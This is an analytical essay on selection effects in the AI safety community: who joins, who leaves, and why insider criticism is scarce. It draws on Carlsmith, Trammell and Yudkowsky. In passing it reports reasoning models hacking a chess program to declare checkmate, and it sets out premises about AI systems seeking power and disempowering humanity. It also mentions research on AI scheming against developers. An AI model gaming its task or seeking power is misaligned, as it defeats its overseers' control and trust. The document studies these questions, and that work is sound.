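# Who becomes an insider critic of AI safety: self-selection, departures and the objections that go unheard

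## The AI safety community and the people who criticize it from within

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organizations and forums that work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Many of them have roots in the effective altruism and rationalist movements. People usually join because they find the case for worry convincing, and those who are unconvinced tend to work on other things. The community still has critics among its current and former members. How much weight their objections, or the scarcity of those objections, should carry depends partly on how people become insider critics.

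### The basic argument

Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070. Slightly compressed, they run as follows:

1. People will become able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand how the world will respond to them. The incentives to build such systems will be strong.
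2. Building systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
3. Some of the systems that people deploy will in fact seek power, because more resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any goal, including a wrong one.
4. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
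5. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The second step rests on a familiar problem in machine learning, which is that systems often learn something other than what their developers wanted. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in 2025 for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives two examples. Some reasoning models, told only to win at chess, hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. Another system was trained on a simple racing game in which a shiny coin always lay along its route. When the coin lay off the shortest path, the system still veered toward it and sometimes lost. Neither failure matters much in a game, but the worry is that a system that can plan around the people trying to correct it could make the same kind of error.

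Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the estimates. His result was about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to above 10 percent. The multiplication explains much of the later disagreement. Two people can both think each of six premises is more likely than not, but if one gives each premise a 60 percent chance and the other gives each 90 percent, the first arrives at a little under 5 percent (0.6⁶) and the second at 53 percent.

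Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses another version of the argument, with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) treats the claim that superhuman systems will be "goal-directed" at all as a separate step. Some people consider a very sudden jump in AI abilities essential to the argument, but Carlsmith does not. So a person who says they reject "the argument" may be rejecting a version that its defenders gave up or never held.

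### Origins and money

The community grew out of two movements. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and his writings drew many readers into the rationalist movement, a loose network of people interested in better reasoning whose main forum is LessWrong. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article published in late 2025 by the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit those writings, and his lengthy *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later helped bring the ideas into universities.

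Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar or per career, supplied much of the AI safety community's money. It first focused largely on malaria nets and deworming, and now ranks existential risk from AI among its top concerns.

Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton treat the AI safety community as a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined but typical member, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student finds friends, reading and an employer through connected groups.

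Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares eleven funders, partly from best guesses and with some double counting. Adding up its figures gives Coefficient Giving roughly 70 percent of the total in 2025 and a bit over half of what the funders expect to give in 2026. Its share is falling because other funders are arriving, including the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million. Still, the salaries of full-time AI safety researchers outside companies and universities very often come, directly or indirectly,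 from Coefficient Giving.

### How a person gets in

People entering the AI safety community start by reading, then often take a course. BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes free online courses that began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and have since trained more than 10,000 people. Bootcamps are the next step. ML4Good (2026), which runs several of them, looks for applicants who have already taken a BlueDot or university course, attended a local group's events or read widely, and who want to move on to a fellowship, a job or a project of their own.

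The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made offers to about 120, or about 5 percent (MATS, 2026). Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and about three quarters stay on for a funded extension. MATS reports that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work in the field. In a voluntary survey of alumni, which probably over-represents the successful ones, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their research skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference.

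The published selection stages test coding, research taste and reasoning, but not belief. However, MATS describes an ideal applicant who already knows the field as well as a BlueDot graduate and is strongly motivated to make a career in it. It is hard to see why someone who thinks the risk is imaginary would have that motivation. Skeptics don't apply, so nobody has to reject them. This self-selection acts as an entry filter, because people who find the arguments unconvincing stop engaging before they become members.

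The AI Alignment Forum, a researchers' discussion site run by the LessWrong team, admits members less formally. Only members can post there without review or promote other people's work to it. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it had 50 to 100 members in 2021, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. People were likely to be offered membership only after several existing members were excited about their work. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?* a moderator writes that he expects to judge candidates by whether he would reliably promote their comments, and admits that it is hard to explain in detail what makes a comment helpful.

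*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) illustrates the drawback of such a rule. The moderators had turned down the researcher who wrote it, after what he calls a long and opaque process. He had co-written a post summarizing 70 papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), but when it appeared on the forum, he could not answer the comments under it. The FAQ, as revised in August 2021, lets people join the discussion of their own promoted posts. The moderators were judging quality, and nothing in his case suggests that they objected to his opinions. But when existing members judge quality, a newcomer who shares their assumptions has less to explain.

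### Reporting on the field's insularity

Transformer describes AI safety as a field concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where funders and researchers work in the same few buildings and some of them live with, date and socialize with only one another. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a small research team, said that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

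The same report includes a warning about evidence from researchers who studied claims that AI systems "scheme" against their developers. They noted that most papers making such claims come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community. They compared the situation to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, but want studies of it to use better controls.

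By April 2026 the complaint had become political. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that years of closed-door work left the community with few allies among the public. It adds that the community includes few of the people AI already affects most, such as graduates looking for work or women whom strangers humiliate with deepfakes. The article cites a survey of 17 prominent experts, evidently *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Their biggest complaints about the community's conduct were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular".

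Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. The outlet still criticizes the community that Coefficient Giving funds, but the funding may help explain why neither article disputes that the danger is real. Both articles also rely mainly on interviews, which show that insiders and academics close to the community complain of groupthink but can't show how many objections go unspoken.

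The AI safety community is also less isolated than it was. Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to the feeling that someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion", but she now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

### Kinds of critic and kinds of disagreement

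An insider critic takes part in the community and publicly disputes some of its arguments or conclusions, but may still believe the basic case. Katja Grace, for example, published her list of "holes" in that case on the website of AI Impacts, a research project within the community, and added that she might well think a given hole could be filled.

A former member worked or took an active part in the community and then left. Leaving is weak evidence of doubt, since people also leave because a grant runs out or they have a child. A lapsed sympathizer once accepted the case for AI existential risk but no longer does, and may never have joined anything. One person can be both, but enough people are only one of the two that it is worth asking which label applies.

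Critics also differ in what they dispute. Some deny that the risk is real, usually by rejecting one of the five steps outright. Others accept that it is real but think it much smaller or further off than their colleagues do. People who share the same premises can differ widely on this, and Carlsmith's own estimate doubled in about a year. Many accept both the risk and its urgency but object to what the community does about it. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks that a mass movement would dilute the cause, while Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that Congress will ignore the cause without one. 80,000 Hours in effect treats the question of what to do as separate, because its article argues both that the danger is real and that work on it is neglected and tractable, and a reader could accept the first claim but doubt that anyone has found useful work to do.

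Objections about what to do seem to be the easiest to voice from inside, because a person can make them without questioning why they took the job. The 17 experts' complaints were of this kind.

People who quit AI companies because they have become *more* worried about AI are a different group from the AI safety community's disillusioned former members. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. These people criticize their employers but agree with the AI safety community that the risk is real.

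### Selection and persuasion

A selection effect is a pattern in a group's views that comes from who is in the group rather than from what its members learned there. Suppose a hundred people try a winter swimming club in October. Twenty love the cold water from the first morning, and the other eighty hate it and stop coming. A visitor in January would hear all twenty remaining swimmers say that cold water does them good, though none of them has changed their mind since autumn.

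At a second club, a hundred people arrive with no opinion about cold water. All of them stay, a coach explains the case for it, and by January ninety are convinced. This is a persuasion effect, a change in views caused by hearing the arguments. A visitor in January hears nearly the same thing at both clubs.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat the members' agreement as evidence. Agreement is informative to the extent that it would be more common if the claim were true than if it were false:

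P(members agree | claim true) / P(members agree | claim false)

At the second club the ratio may be well above 1, provided that people there respond to good reasons more than to bad ones. At the first club only enthusiasts remain, whatever cold water does to the body, so the ratio is close to 1 and the visitor should hardly change their mind in either direction. Such weak evidence for the benefits of cold water doesn't count against them, and the water may still be excellent for the heart.

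Selection can also favor good judgment. If the eighty left because they had misunderstood the coach, the opinion of those who stayed is a better guide than a poll of everyone who came in October. To find out, the visitor would need to ask some of the eighty why they left.

The AI safety community has many people in the position of the eighty. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people, while AI safety organizations employed only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, a rough count that misses academics who do similar work under other names. Some of the rest rejected a step of the argument. Others accepted all of it but found no opening, and MATS alone turned away about 2,000 applicants in a single round. These totals don't show how many people belong to each group.

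## How people dropping out along the way shapes the objections insiders hear

People who reject one step of an argument usually stop listening to the rest of it. Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued in a blog post that the people who keep listening therefore come to agree with one another and to see each objection they meet as mistaken, whether or not the argument's conclusion is true. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the central passage on LessWrong under Trammell's title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a question that believers in unusual claims often ask about their critics.

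### Trammell's model

Someone hears an unusual claim. Trammell's examples are that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent in the world. The person listens to a first round of arguments and forms an impression of their strength:

perceived strength = true strength + random error

The error averages zero, so people don't systematically overrate or underrate arguments. A person whose impression falls below some threshold loses interest and drops out. Everyone else tells the believer their remaining objections, the believer replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

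After a few rounds of argument, most of the people who have studied the subject deeply believe the claim, because the later arguments reached only those who happened to like the earlier ones. Trammell thinks that if people chosen at random had to hear all the arguments, most would remain unpersuaded, a prediction that experiments can test.

He finds long, informal arguments even more disturbing. If every step sounds plausible, people drop out at different steps, each rejecting one that most observers would accept. Even if nobody is dishonest or unusually biased, believers can then reassure themselves, correctly, that most people who have studied the arguments agree with them and that any particular skeptic's reason looks wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply.

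### A thousand hearers and five steps

Suppose 1,000 people start listening to an argument with five steps, as many as in the compressed version of Carlsmith's. Suppose also that 80 percent of people accept any given step, and that whether someone accepts one step doesn't affect whether they accept another.

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave at it | Share of its hearers who end up believing everything |
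|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

At the end, 328 people believe the whole argument and 672 have left. Each of the 672 rejected a step that four people in five accept and that all 328 believers accept. A believer who meets a few of the leavers will hear one object to step one and another to step four, and will notice that they disagree with each other. Two thirds of the people who started listening rejected some part of the argument, but a believer who hears such scattered objections may naturally conclude that the skeptics have no real case.

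The last column of the table shows that the claim "most people who have engaged with the arguments believe them" is false of those who heard one or two steps, barely true of those who heard three, and clearly true of those who got to the end.

The believers also tend to overrate the arguments, though they can be entirely sincere. If people's errors in judging each step follow a bell curve and 80 percent accept it, the step's true strength is 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold for acceptance. But the people who underrated the step enough to reject it have left, and those who remain place it 1.19 standard deviations above the threshold, on average.

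Trammell's claim that "most would remain unpersuaded" depends on the numbers assumed. If 90 percent of people accepted each step, 590 of the 1,000 would get through all five, and a majority of randomly chosen people would be persuaded.

### What an outsider can infer

We can use the same arithmetic to work out which observations are useful evidence. Suppose that people accept each step of a true claim with probability 0.85 and each step of a false one with probability 0.75. If their errors in judging a step follow a bell curve, the arguments for the true claim are stronger by about a third of a standard deviation of those errors. This difference is smaller than the typical error, so whether a particular person accepts a step depends more on chance than on whether the claim is true.

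An outsider who meets only believers will hear everyone agree with the claim whether or not it is true. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who gave the claim a 10 percent chance beforehand should still give it 10 percent.

Now suppose the outsider picks one of the thousand at random before anyone has heard anything, and this person goes on to accept all five steps. The probability of accepting all five is 0.85⁵, or 0.444, if the claim is true and 0.75⁵, or 0.237, if it is false. The ratio is about 1.87, which is enough to raise the outsider's probability that the claim is true from 10 percent to 17 percent. If the person drops out at any step, the ratio is 0.73 and the outsider's probability should fall from 10 percent to about 7.5 percent.

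Believers can also count their own acceptance in this way, because each of them would know if they had rejected a step. But they shouldn't add the agreement of everyone else who reached the end, since the people who disagreed have already dropped out.

An outsider could learn a good deal from the number of people who believe a claim if anybody knew how many had heard it. A true claim heard by 1,000 people and a false one heard by 1,870 both end up with about 444 believers. BlueDot can count the people who took its courses, but nobody has counted the readers who gave up on *Superintelligence* after a chapter.

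The number of objections to the later steps is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. At step one, 150 people object to the true claim and 250 to the false one. By step five, the numbers are 78 and 79. The false claim's last step is easier to reject, but so many people have already left that about as many object to it as to the true claim's last step. An insider who expects a bad argument to attract more criticism at its most advanced stage will be wrong in a case like this.

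### When the assumptions fail

The calculation makes three assumptions that aren't quite true of AI safety: a person's reactions to different steps are independent, nobody becomes a better or worse judge along the way, and people who leave don't come back.

Some people are easier to convince than others. Suppose half the people accept each step with a probability of 95 percent and the other half with a probability of 65 percent, which still averages 80 percent. Of 1,000 people, 445 now accept all five steps, and 387 of them come from the easily convinced half. One in five people in the general population would reject step five if they heard it, but only about one in ten of those who reach it do. So insiders see too few objectors and overestimate how persuasive the step is.

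People who are "easily convinced" are not necessarily gullible. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people are far better than everyone else, and a small group with a strange belief could consist of those people. It could also be a group misled by a selection effect, and outsiders will find it very hard to tell which. Arithmetic can't settle the question, so someone has to check whether the group is right about other things.

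What people pick up along the way can make their acceptance stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose the first three steps work as before, but by the last two the remaining hearers know enough to accept a true step 90 percent of the time and a false one only 60 percent. A random hearer's acceptance of every step then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 instead of 1.87. But people who stay also acquire friends, jobs and a vocabulary. If these lead them to accept the last two steps 98 percent of the time, whether or not the steps are true, the ratio falls to about 1.46. In both cases, the believers' unanimity still provides no evidence, because the doubters leave.

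Insiders would understand the objections better if more of the people who dropped out came back. If half of those who leave at each step later change their minds and continue, 590 people end up believing, including 262 who once rejected at least one step. Many of them could explain from memory an objection they once held and what answered it.

The assumption that matters most for insider critics is that everyone who is unconvinced drops out. If one in ten instead stays and argues, critics make up 11 percent of the group when the claim is true and 24 percent when it is false, so the amount of internal dissent is evidence about whether the claim is true. But an outsider also has to know how willing critics are to stay, because if the claim is false and only one in 25 stays, critics again make up about 11 percent. Members who leave after joining complicate the count further.

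Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, doubted that people go through arguments in order and quit at the first bad one. He suggested that they sample all of the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the whole case, though he didn't think this made much difference. The believers who remain are unanimous either way, but someone who left because they were tired of the whole case may have no single objection to offer for a believer to refute.

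### A weak early step

In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduced, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn also argued that a weaker step in a movement's case will lead to fewer objections to the steps after it. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening story drives away everyone except the people likely to pay. An abrasive leader can have a similar effect, because fewer people bother to read him and he can then point out that nobody has refuted him.

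In the five-step example, suppose only 20 percent of people accept step one, while 80 percent of those who reach each later step still accept it. Step one now attracts 800 objections, and the other four together attract 118, down from 472. If step two has a serious flaw that one hearer in 200 would spot, the chance that anyone spots it falls from 98 percent to 63 percent.

1a3orn argued that belief systems compete, and that those with such a filter survive whether or not anyone planned it. That seems only half right, because the weak first step also cuts the number of believers from 328 to 82, leaving fewer people to spread the movement. Fraudsters want to lose doubtful people early because each one takes up their time, but a movement that needs researchers and voters usually wants to keep them.

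Many people stop at the first mention of machines taking over, which sounds like science fiction. This doesn't show that the case for AI existential risk has a weak early step, since a step can sound absurd and be correct. Even if it is correct, the later steps would still have too few critics.

### What it means that outsiders won't engage

Raemon, another commenter on Noosphere89's post, came to believe in AI risk partly by reading its critics. He held off for about four years because he could imagine clever people talking him into the belief. Then he read the critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and thought they failed to address the main points. He has since seen critics who engage with most of those points. None persuaded him that the danger is small, but some changed how he thinks about what to do.

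Noosphere89 conceded that bad criticism is some evidence for the thing criticized, but not much. The model supports this view, because people who lose interest at step one have no reason to study steps two to five, so their objections will be shallow whether or not the claim is true.

Trammell returned to the subject in *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on when members of the effective altruism community should trust one another's judgment. He uses the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, who disagree about AI. Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky has studied the question for decades and is worried, but he still isn't worried himself. Trammell counts Yudkowsky's testimony as evidence for the risk and Zuckerberg's indifference to it as evidence against, and he thinks both become stronger the more expert Yudkowsky is. People sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg because he has spent far less time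 on the arguments, but Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism best, and few people think this settles whether Sikhism is true.

This rests on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two people who start from the same prior probabilities, update them correctly, and have common knowledge of both facts cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. So if two people do knowingly disagree, they must differ, or suspect that they differ, in their starting assumptions or in how well they reason, because a difference in information alone can't explain the disagreement.

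Trammell's practical rule is to find out where a group's unusual belief came from. An observer should move toward the group's view if its members began with ordinary opinions and changed them after studying the question, and away from it if they held the unusual opinion from the start.

His numerical example has equal numbers of skeptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. A researcher investigates. There is a 10 percent chance that her findings justify raising anyone's probability by 1/6, a 10 percent chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 80 percent chance that they show nothing. She announces a probability of 1/2.

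Most people can't tell whether she is a skeptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so they raise their probabilities by only 1/54. A skeptic goes from 33 percent to 35. But an acquaintance who knows that she used to be a skeptic can infer that she found something and should raise their probability by the full 1/6, while one who knows that she was always an enthusiast should not change theirs.

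The complaint that critics "haven't engaged" is partly justified, because someone who has watched the AI safety community for years may know that particular members changed their minds for good reasons, which outsiders may not know. In a comment under the essay, Trammell agreed that members can know from the inside whether their movement grew because its evidence persuaded people or because of selection and charisma. But this is hard for members to judge because it means assessing their own friends.

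### Nuño Sempere's doubts

In early 2023, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, applied Trammell's model to AI in an essay about why very high estimates of the risk, such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, while no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

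He quoted a fellow forecaster on why not. A person whose first reaction is that the risk can't be above one in a million will probably not spend years as a dissident in the field, and will go off and do something else. The forecaster was especially worried about losing sensible people with relevant knowledge, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger models will be enough, engineers who find progress in machine learning plodding, and policy experts who expect things to be safe by default. (Progress since then has been hard on the engineers' view. People who leave can be wrong too.)

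The forecaster expected that these people, if asked for their reasons as they left, would give weak answers and the community would have good rebuttals. If they had to spend years improving their arguments, their case might be much more competitive. The forecaster compared this to the websites that rebut creationism, where the side with most of the prepared answers is right. The imbalance undermines the inference from winning the arguments to being correct, but it does not show that the community is wrong. Other members of the group had counterpoints, and one person conceded in reply that the same suspicion would fall on any young scientific theory that later proved correct.

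Sempere had also heard people who were very worried about AI say that each newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case, and that they can convince each one by talking to them individually. He thought this was unfair, because each newcomer has one objection while the insider can draw on the whole community's replies. A fair comparison would collect everyone's objections first and weigh them together. These newcomers correspond to Trammell's 672 leavers, whom the believers meet one at a time.

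The essay contains several other doubts, which do not depend on who leaves:

- Arguments that need many things to go wrong in sequence should give lower probabilities. Sempere felt social pressure to accept a rebuttal by Nate Soares of MIRI, who considers Carlsmith's multiplication biased, when he would have preferred to give each view some weight.
- Many of the concepts predate modern machine learning. People formed them by imagining idealized reasoners or much-improved versions of older programs, and Sempere wasn't sure which worries carry over.
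- An arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but that doesn't show when the danger arrives. It might appear earlier in milder forms.
- AI could match the industrial revolution in importance without going any further.

Sempere also distrusted some of the community's social life. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he noted that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false. He had seen this at a rationality camp for young people. He also quoted a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on better thinking. The cofounder had left and accused CFAR of having a half-hidden aim of frightening participants about AI. Sempere thought his own experience might not generalize, and said the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and tried to improve.

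He still considered the risk important, but objected to treating it as nearly certain. He put the chance that advanced power-seeking systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070 at about 40 percent, and the chance of doom at around 10 percent, close to Carlsmith's revised figure. He leaned toward measures, such as bunkers, that would help against several kinds of catastrophe.

He also admitted that he was partly arguing against views from 2016 to 2019 that he had not fully digested and that perhaps nobody still held. He expected his essay to suffer from the imbalance it described, because he had spent a few days on it and the community could easily spend weeks on the rebuttal.

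### The reply from MIRI

The most detailed rebuttal came from a commenter who worked in research communications at MIRI, apparently Rob Bensinger, whose Alignment Forum profile says he works in communications there. He agreed that selection effects exist but thought they were minor.

Part of his case was that the debate is old. He argued that even if ten times as much effort had gone into reasons to worry as into reasons to relax, the imbalance matters far less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. That is a good reply for objections that somebody notices on a first reading. With ten times as many hearers, 820 people in the five-step example would object to the last step, and together they would miss few simple mistakes. But some objections take years to develop, and more people who each leave after an afternoon won't produce those.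 Bensinger himself thought the skeptical side's effort had been shallower, the sort of thing people come up with to win an argument at the water cooler.

He also held that people can judge the arguments directly, and that dealing with selection effects usually means spending a few more minutes on Google to find the other side's points. This is right in principle, and it works best where the evidence is clear. If an argument has five steps, and people accept each one 95 percent of the time when the claim is true but only 50 percent of the time when it is false, then a random listener is about 25 times as likely to accept all five when the claim is true. Sempere agreed that experiments, proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but said fuzzy ones would move him much less. Searching also only finds objections that somebody wrote down, and most people who left to do something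 else never wrote theirs down.

Bensinger also argued that social pressure outside the community runs the other way. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on existential risk, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their field is safe. Academics have reason to avoid the subject because papers on it are hard to publish. Around 2010, even effective altruists had reason to play down a danger that sounded cranky. By 2023, he thought, they had reason to hold medium-sized estimates of the risk, high enough to look serious but lower than MIRI's.

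This is a fair reason to give less weight to outsiders' disbelief. But it doesn't make insiders' agreement more informative, because outsiders' bias can't correct for how insiders were selected. Pressure to ignore a topic also worsens the shortage of careful objections. The incentives he described have shifted since 2023, as funding for AI safety has grown.

His account of MIRI's history is more persuasive. The organization first set out to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky changed his mind within a few years after examining his assumption that it would go well. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving when he found it too gloomy. Under Trammell's rule, an observer should move toward a belief formed this way, because its holder first believed the opposite and had reasons to keep believing it. But this is mainly evidence about Yudkowsky, since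 the people who joined later because his writings appealed to them did not each go through the same change of mind.

Sempere observed that Bensinger had a title at MIRI, while nobody drew a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger pointed to a long list he had published of reasons to worry *less* about AI. Another commenter said this was a single post against a much larger body of writing on the other side. Bensinger replied that counting posts proves nothing without some idea of why people wrote them, because anyone who believes in a danger will write more about it than about its absence. Sempere said he had not accused anyone of hiding arguments. He noted that medieval theologians produced many proofs of God's existence without any conspiracy, and he thought the problem could arise in a group even if every member was honest. Sempere has the stronger argument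 on this point, since in Trammell's model the whole effect arises among honest people.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, found the insiders' arguments fairly persuasive but had already lowered the resulting estimate to about 5 percent because of worries like Sempere's. They warned that if readers routinely discount insiders' claims, insiders have a reason to state more extreme numbers. Another commenter suspected that 5 percent had become a stand-in for "can't rule it out" and asked why the answer was one in twenty and not one in a thousand.

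## What departures do to the views of those who remain

The entry filter affects who joins the AI safety community, but members can also leave. If those with doubts leave first, the average opinion shifts even though nobody who remains has changed their mind. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named this effect after a method physicists use to chill atoms. They trap a cloud of atoms behind an energy barrier slightly too high for the average atom to cross. Occasionally a collision makes one atom fast enough to escape, and it carries away more than the average energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average.

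Yudkowsky suggested that departures could explain why some cults seem more fervent after a prophecy fails. In his account, the first people to leave are probably the relatively skeptical ones, who had been restraining everyone else, so the group could become more fanatical even without cognitive dissonance, the usual explanation. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence or with one's own actions. For example, someone who has given away their house because the world is ending can't easily admit the mistake, so they believe harder.

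He also described a second stage, in which this selection effect leads to a persuasion effect: the remaining members hear arguments from only one side, and some become more extreme. One of his examples is a transhumanist mailing list where a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, after which the list moved well to the left. His examples are anecdotes, and he offered no measurements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* pointed out that Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice theory.

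### Ten members

Suppose the ten members of a group put their p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The average is 45.5 percent. If the two lowest leave, the average of the other eight is 55 percent. The member at 20 percent used to be 25.5 points below the average and had two colleagues who were less worried. Now this member is 35 points below the average and is the least worried person in the group.

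If that is uncomfortable enough to make the member leave too, the process continues. Suppose anyone who is at least 30 points below the average quits:

| Members remaining | Average p(doom) | Lowest p(doom) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.5% | 5% | 40.5 points |
| 8 | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| 7 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 6 | 65% | 40% | 25 points |

The departures stop at six members. By then the average has risen by almost 20 points, though no remaining member has changed their view.

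The size of the shift depends on how many people leave and how unusual their views are. If a fraction f of the members leave, then

rise in the average = f / (1 − f) × (old average − leavers' average)

When the members at 5 and 10 percent leave, the share leaving (f) is 0.2 and their average is 38 points below the group's. The average among those who remain therefore rises by f/(1 − f) × 38 = 0.25 × 38 = 9.5 points. If only 5 percent of a large community leaves, and the leavers are 10 points less worried than average, the rise is about half a point.

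In Yudkowsky's second stage, the average rises further only if the more numerous worried members pull the others up more than the others pull them down. If the eight remaining members each move a fifth of the way toward their average, the member at 20 percent goes up to 27 and the member at 90 goes down to 83, but the average stays at 55. The worried members could well have the stronger pull in a group that mostly discusses reasons to worry.

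As with the winter swimmers, the shift is no evidence either way about whether the remaining members are right.

Yudkowsky advised waiting well past the point where ejecting a dissenter seems justified, because once the old outliers have gone, someone else becomes the oddball. He thought it useful to keep one or two articulate people who disagree with nearly everything, since they make milder disagreement look normal. In the example, the member at 5 percent makes the disagreement of the member at 20 percent look normal. But he also took seriously Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes progress only once its members stop explaining themselves to outsiders. He admitted, too, that his theory of moderation might not have served him well in practice.

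### The flying-saucer group

Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had infiltrated the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted a flood on December 21, 1954, and said flying saucers would rescue the believers. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, according to the book, the committed members held their beliefs more firmly and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. Yudkowsky noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and asked whether that person was likely to be an average member.

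In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims are false. Martin's followers had sought converts for months before the predicted date. They sent her prophecy to magazines, planned a book, and tried hard to convert some visiting teenage boys. The group dissolved soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

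The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he acted the part. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and left the house, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message that became the book's main evidence of persisting belief only after he returned. In it, she explained that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's paper.

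Part of Yudkowsky's account survives, since doubters did leave early. *When Prophecy Fails* counted 33 people at meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed and 18 were hardly members at all. Kelly's paper, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, lists several people who drifted away before the last deadline, including a new follower who went for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. But the people who stayed kept up the belief for some days, and then most of them went their separate ways rather than forming a smaller, fiercer group. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the paper noted that this should affect how people read Yudkowsky's essay. The arithmetic of the ten members still holds without the saucer group, but the essay has lost a main example of what it set out to explain.

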